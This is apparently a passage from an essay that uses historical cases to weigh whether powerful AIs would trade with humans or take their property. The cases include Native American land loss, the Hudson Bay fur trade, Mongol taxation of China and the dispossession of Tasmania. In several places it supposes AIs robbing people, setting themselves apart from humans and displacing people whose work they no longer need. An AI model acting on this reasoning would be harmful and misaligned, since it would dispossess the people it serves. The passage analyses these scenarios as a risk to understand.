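The timing of the army's growth is less clear. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative emphasises the period after the Civil War ended in 1865. The United States had soldiers before either war, and in 1838 it used them to march the Cherokee from Georgia to what is now Oklahoma.

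Newer evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026) collected data on violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. Using mine discoveries to identify places where settlers arrived early, they find that small groups of settlers in counties with almost no government drove most of the conflicts, and that the killing stopped when state institutions arrived.

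The two accounts may describe different kinds of violence. An army could make large campaigns easier for settlers who wanted land, while miners far from any court killed people on their own initiative. But if Allen and colleagues are right, a strong state could also reduce violence, and settlers could choose raiding over trading without an army's help.

They also find fewer deaths where a tribe had military strength and a strong hierarchy. Such a tribe could inflict serious losses on attackers, and its leaders were probably better able to make a deal and hold members to it. This suggests that humans' ability to negotiate as a group may matter for peace with AIs, as well as their ability to fight.

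In an economy of AIs, an AI that robbed people could keep what it took while bearing only part of the damage to property rights, much as settlers gained land while taxpayers paid for the war. The other AIs would have to organise to stop it.

### When the prize was fur

Europeans and Native Americans traded around Hudson Bay for generations. Carlos and Lewis write in *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* that Native Americans trapped all the furs that English and French merchants bought there in the eighteenth century. Good pelts come only from places with severe winters, as Carlos and Lewis explain in *The Economic History of the Fur Trade, 1670-1870*, and European hatmakers wanted them because beaver hats had become fashionable.

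A merchant could not have gained much by seizing the land. The animals were spread over a huge area, and the people who knew how to find and trap them already lived there. Without those people's work, the land would have yielded few furs.

The Hudson's Bay Company therefore paid for what it wanted. It valued everything in a unit called "made beaver" and published a standard price list. According to Commonplace's *Want good hat*, the company's records include 60 to 70 kinds of goods that hunters could buy. Posts near French rivals had to offer competitive prices, and their managers had to explain any departure from the list to London.

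Carlos and Lewis (2001), in *Trade, Consumption, and the Native Economy*, studied the accounts of the company's York Factory post from 1716 to 1770. As the price of furs rose, hunters responded as the company would have hoped, putting more effort into the trade and buying more European goods. A growing share of their spending went to tobacco, alcohol and other luxuries.

Where the company had no rivals, it could offer hunters worse terms. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* describes it as the only buyer of furs and the only seller of goods in the areas it controlled. It began paying Indigenous people in cash only in the late nineteenth century, when railways brought competitors closer. Because it paid no cash before then, hunters had to sell their furs at the post where they wanted to shop.

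The fur trade is probably the best historical case for the view that valuable work protects the people who do it. But the company's employees were also few and far from home, and would have struggled to conquer anyone. Russian fur traders in the Aleutian Islands wanted skilled hunters too, and in the eighteenth century they took hostages to force Aleut men to hunt sea otters. Both groups of traders had a reason to keep the hunters alive because they needed skilled work, but this did not ensure fair pay.

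Passing through land also caused less bloodshed than settling it. Hill, reviewing a history of the overland trails, reports that Native Americans killed 362 emigrants and whites killed 426 Native Americans between 1840 and 1860, or about 39 deaths a year in total. Most of the larger attacks on wagon trains came later, as Native Americans saw settlers using up their resources and as the army attacked more often.

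### How purchase became force

The United States at first preferred to buy land from Native nations, even though settlers could farm it themselves and so had little use for the people already there. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war would cost taxpayers a thousand times what a few intruders' settlements were worth, and that he would rather send armed men against the intruders. Native nations were then powerful and might have sided with a European rival.

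The Independent Institute puts total payments for Native American land at about $800 million by the twentieth century. Spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the lower 48 states, that is about 42 cents an acre. From 1820, the federal government sold public land for at least $1.25 an acre.

The government had to survey the land and find buyers, so a low price does not by itself prove coercion. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested for coercion more directly and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less. The political scientist Arthur Spirling found from the wording of the agreements that they became harsher over the nineteenth century.

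Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* that as white power grew, whites gained control of the rules under which Native Americans sold land. They could then take a great deal of it through transactions that were legal and looked voluntary, so neither simple consent nor simple coercion describes what happened.

One of those rules limited who could buy Native land. In 1763 the British Crown declared itself the only lawful buyer, and in 1790 Congress required every sale to be made under a public treaty with the United States. In 1823 the Supreme Court confirmed that Native nations could not sell to whomever they pleased. The rule protected them from some private swindles, but it also kept other buyers from competing for their land.

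Settlers who occupied land illegally added to the pressure. An 1807 law allowed the government to remove them by force, but officials rarely used it. From 1830, Congress began rewarding the settlers instead, and an 1841 act gave them a permanent right to buy 160 acres at the minimum price before anyone else could. A nation that refused to sell could then expect to lose some of its land anyway, so even a poor offer was worth considering.

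Signing a treaty did not guarantee payment. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California signed treaties giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify them. One of California's senators explained that the reserved land included some of the state's best mining country, and that the whole army could not have kept miners out. The nations lost all of the land, including what they had meant to keep, and received no payment.

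In the bargaining model, each of these changes reduced what Native nations could expect if they refused a deal. A sale under those conditions is closer to the settlements that critics of Barnett call extortion than to trading hotdogs for buns.

Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from Native Americans than most conquerors took from societies closer to them in technology, but he doubts that this was rational. He argues that when Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokee and other nations that had signed treaties, nations further west learned not to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. He blames the seizures on racism and the government's inability to police its own settlers.

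This may be right about the cost of later wars. But Native nations kept signing treaties with the United States for another three decades, and settlers gained valuable farmland, including land in Georgia where prospectors had found gold. Assadi prefers Jefferson's plan to teach Native Americans modern farming, but Foner (2006), in a review of Banner's book, notes that they had already been farming for centuries.

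The American case is a larger problem for Assadi, because taking land from Native nations did not make other owners feel unsafe. In 1840, two years after soldiers marched the Cherokee west, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that nowhere was the love of property keener than in the United States. Murtazashvili calls upholding property rights for some people and not others "selective enforcement." White owners could see the government taking land from Native Americans and still expect it to protect their own.

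AIs might likewise set themselves apart from humans, but Assadi expects the fear of becoming obsolete to stop them. White settlers had no comparable fear because they did not expect to end up in the position of Native Americans.

### Conquerors who kept the inhabitants

Assadi gives other cases in which conquerors took less than they could have. In his interview with Filan, he says that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. The city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. In India, the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948.

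He also tells a story about the Mongol conquest of China. The Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the people keep working and to tax them instead.

All of these conquerors gained from people who stayed alive and kept working. Suppose a region would yield 20 a year as pasture, while its farmers produce 100. A ruler who takes a third of the harvest gets 33, which is more than the pasture would yield. But if a new kind of pasture yielded 50, the ruler would gain more by removing the farmers. The adviser's argument depended on how much the farmers produced, and an AI able to replace them might reach the opposite conclusion.

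The survivors in these cases did not keep their independence either. The Mongols chose between two ways of exploiting people they had conquered, and the way that used fewer resources happened to spare lives. This is closer to the behavior of Thompson's patient thief, who takes part of the zinc every year, than to trade.

Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest example of rational total expropriation. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. On his account, its small population gradually lost many skills, possibly including the ability to make fire, although scholars dispute this. British colonists arrived around 1800 and killed many of the inhabitants in scattered fighting. They moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most died. Descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive today.

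Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with. This seems too strong. In the early 1830s, George Augustus Robinson travelled around the island for the colonial government and persuaded many survivors to leave peacefully, partly by making promises the government did not keep. The two sides could communicate, but the Tasmanians had no way to make the colonists honour an agreement.

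Assadi expects the gap in ability between AIs and people to be smaller at first. He concludes that expropriation is more likely if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that also employ people.

His view that a shared system of property would protect people is plausible, but the Cherokee case weakens it. The Cherokee farmed, had a government modelled partly on the American one, made treaties and took their case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. They still lost their land, even though they were much more closely tied to the American legal system than the Tasmanians were to the British one.

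### The Inquisition and Portuguese trade

Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition as evidence that insecure property discourages trade. Many of its victims were New Christians, whose Jewish ancestors had converted to Christianity, and many of these were merchants. The Inquisition could arrest them and seize their goods, so anyone who lent to them or traded with them also risked a loss.

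Shaw (1993), in *The Inquisition and the Portuguese Economy*, writes that Portugal lost its economic greatness between 1550 and 1750, and that one can argue the Inquisition was to blame. Shaw's caution is sensible because Portugal also spent 60 of those years under Spanish kings and lost much of its Asian trade to the Dutch.

By 1750, according to Shaw, foreign merchants controlled almost all of Portugal's trade. This seems at odds with Salib and Goldstein's claim that the seizures made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there. One explanation is that some foreigners were better protected. A 1654 treaty, for example, shielded English merchants from the Inquisition. If so, the seizures ruined one group of traders and made room for another, much as selective enforcement did in the United States.

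The harm to the economy also did little to stop the Portuguese Inquisition, which lasted from 1536 to 1821. Confiscated property helped pay for it, while the cost of lost trade fell mainly on other people. King João IV had more reason to care about trade. In 1649 he exempted New Christian merchants from confiscation in return for their investment in a company that protected shipping to Brazil. The exemption ended in 1657, the year after he died.

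That bargain is one of the few cases here in which a ruler gave up his power to seize because he wanted something that only willing partners would provide. It lasted eight years. For AIs to maintain a similar bargain with people, they would have to keep wanting what people could offer, and the AIs deciding whether to break it would themselves have to lose something by doing so.

The Inquisition in Majorca drove businesses owned by converts from Judaism into bankruptcy between 1677 and 1681. In *The Tribunal of the Inquisition in Majorca*, Pons and Carpio Elías discuss a theory that local elites find rich minorities useful for staying in power but may sacrifice them when the public becomes discontented. If people became wealthy owners in an economy run by AIs, they would also be a rich minority. Their safety might depend on politics among the AIs as much as on the general value of secure property.

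### Applying the cases to AI

The two sides of this debate chose most of these cases. Assadi cites conquerors who spared people's property, while his opponents cite conquerors who did not. Neither side started from a full list of meetings between strong and weak societies, so we cannot use the cases to estimate how often the strong choose trade. They are more useful for identifying what influenced the choice.

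| Case | What the stronger side wanted | Who could produce it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson Bay | Furs | Native hunters | Trade |
| Aleutian Islands | Furs | Aleut hunters | Forced work |
| Mongol China | Revenue | Chinese farmers | Taxation |
| United States | Farmland and minerals | Settlers | Purchase, then increasingly force |
| Tasmania | Grazing land | Colonists | Near-total dispossession |

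In these few cases, the stronger side kept people alive and working where it needed them to produce what it wanted, and removed them where its own people could do the work. Whether it paid those it kept also depended on how easily they could resist, leave or sell to someone else.

The selection is less informative about an AI that needs no human work. Even the settlers who took Native land depended on other people to farm it, buy the crops and defend the frontier, and they had to persuade or pay those people. No human society has been as self-sufficient as the most powerful AIs that Salib and Goldstein consider, because even the strongest ruler has relied on soldiers and workers who could refuse.

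Settlement is the closest parallel, because the newcomers brought their own replacements for the people they displaced, though it took time for enough of them to arrive. The settler population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to about 38 million in 1870, and Native nations had considerable bargaining power for the first few decades. An AI with enough chips could copy itself much faster, which would leave people less time to use whatever bargaining power they had.
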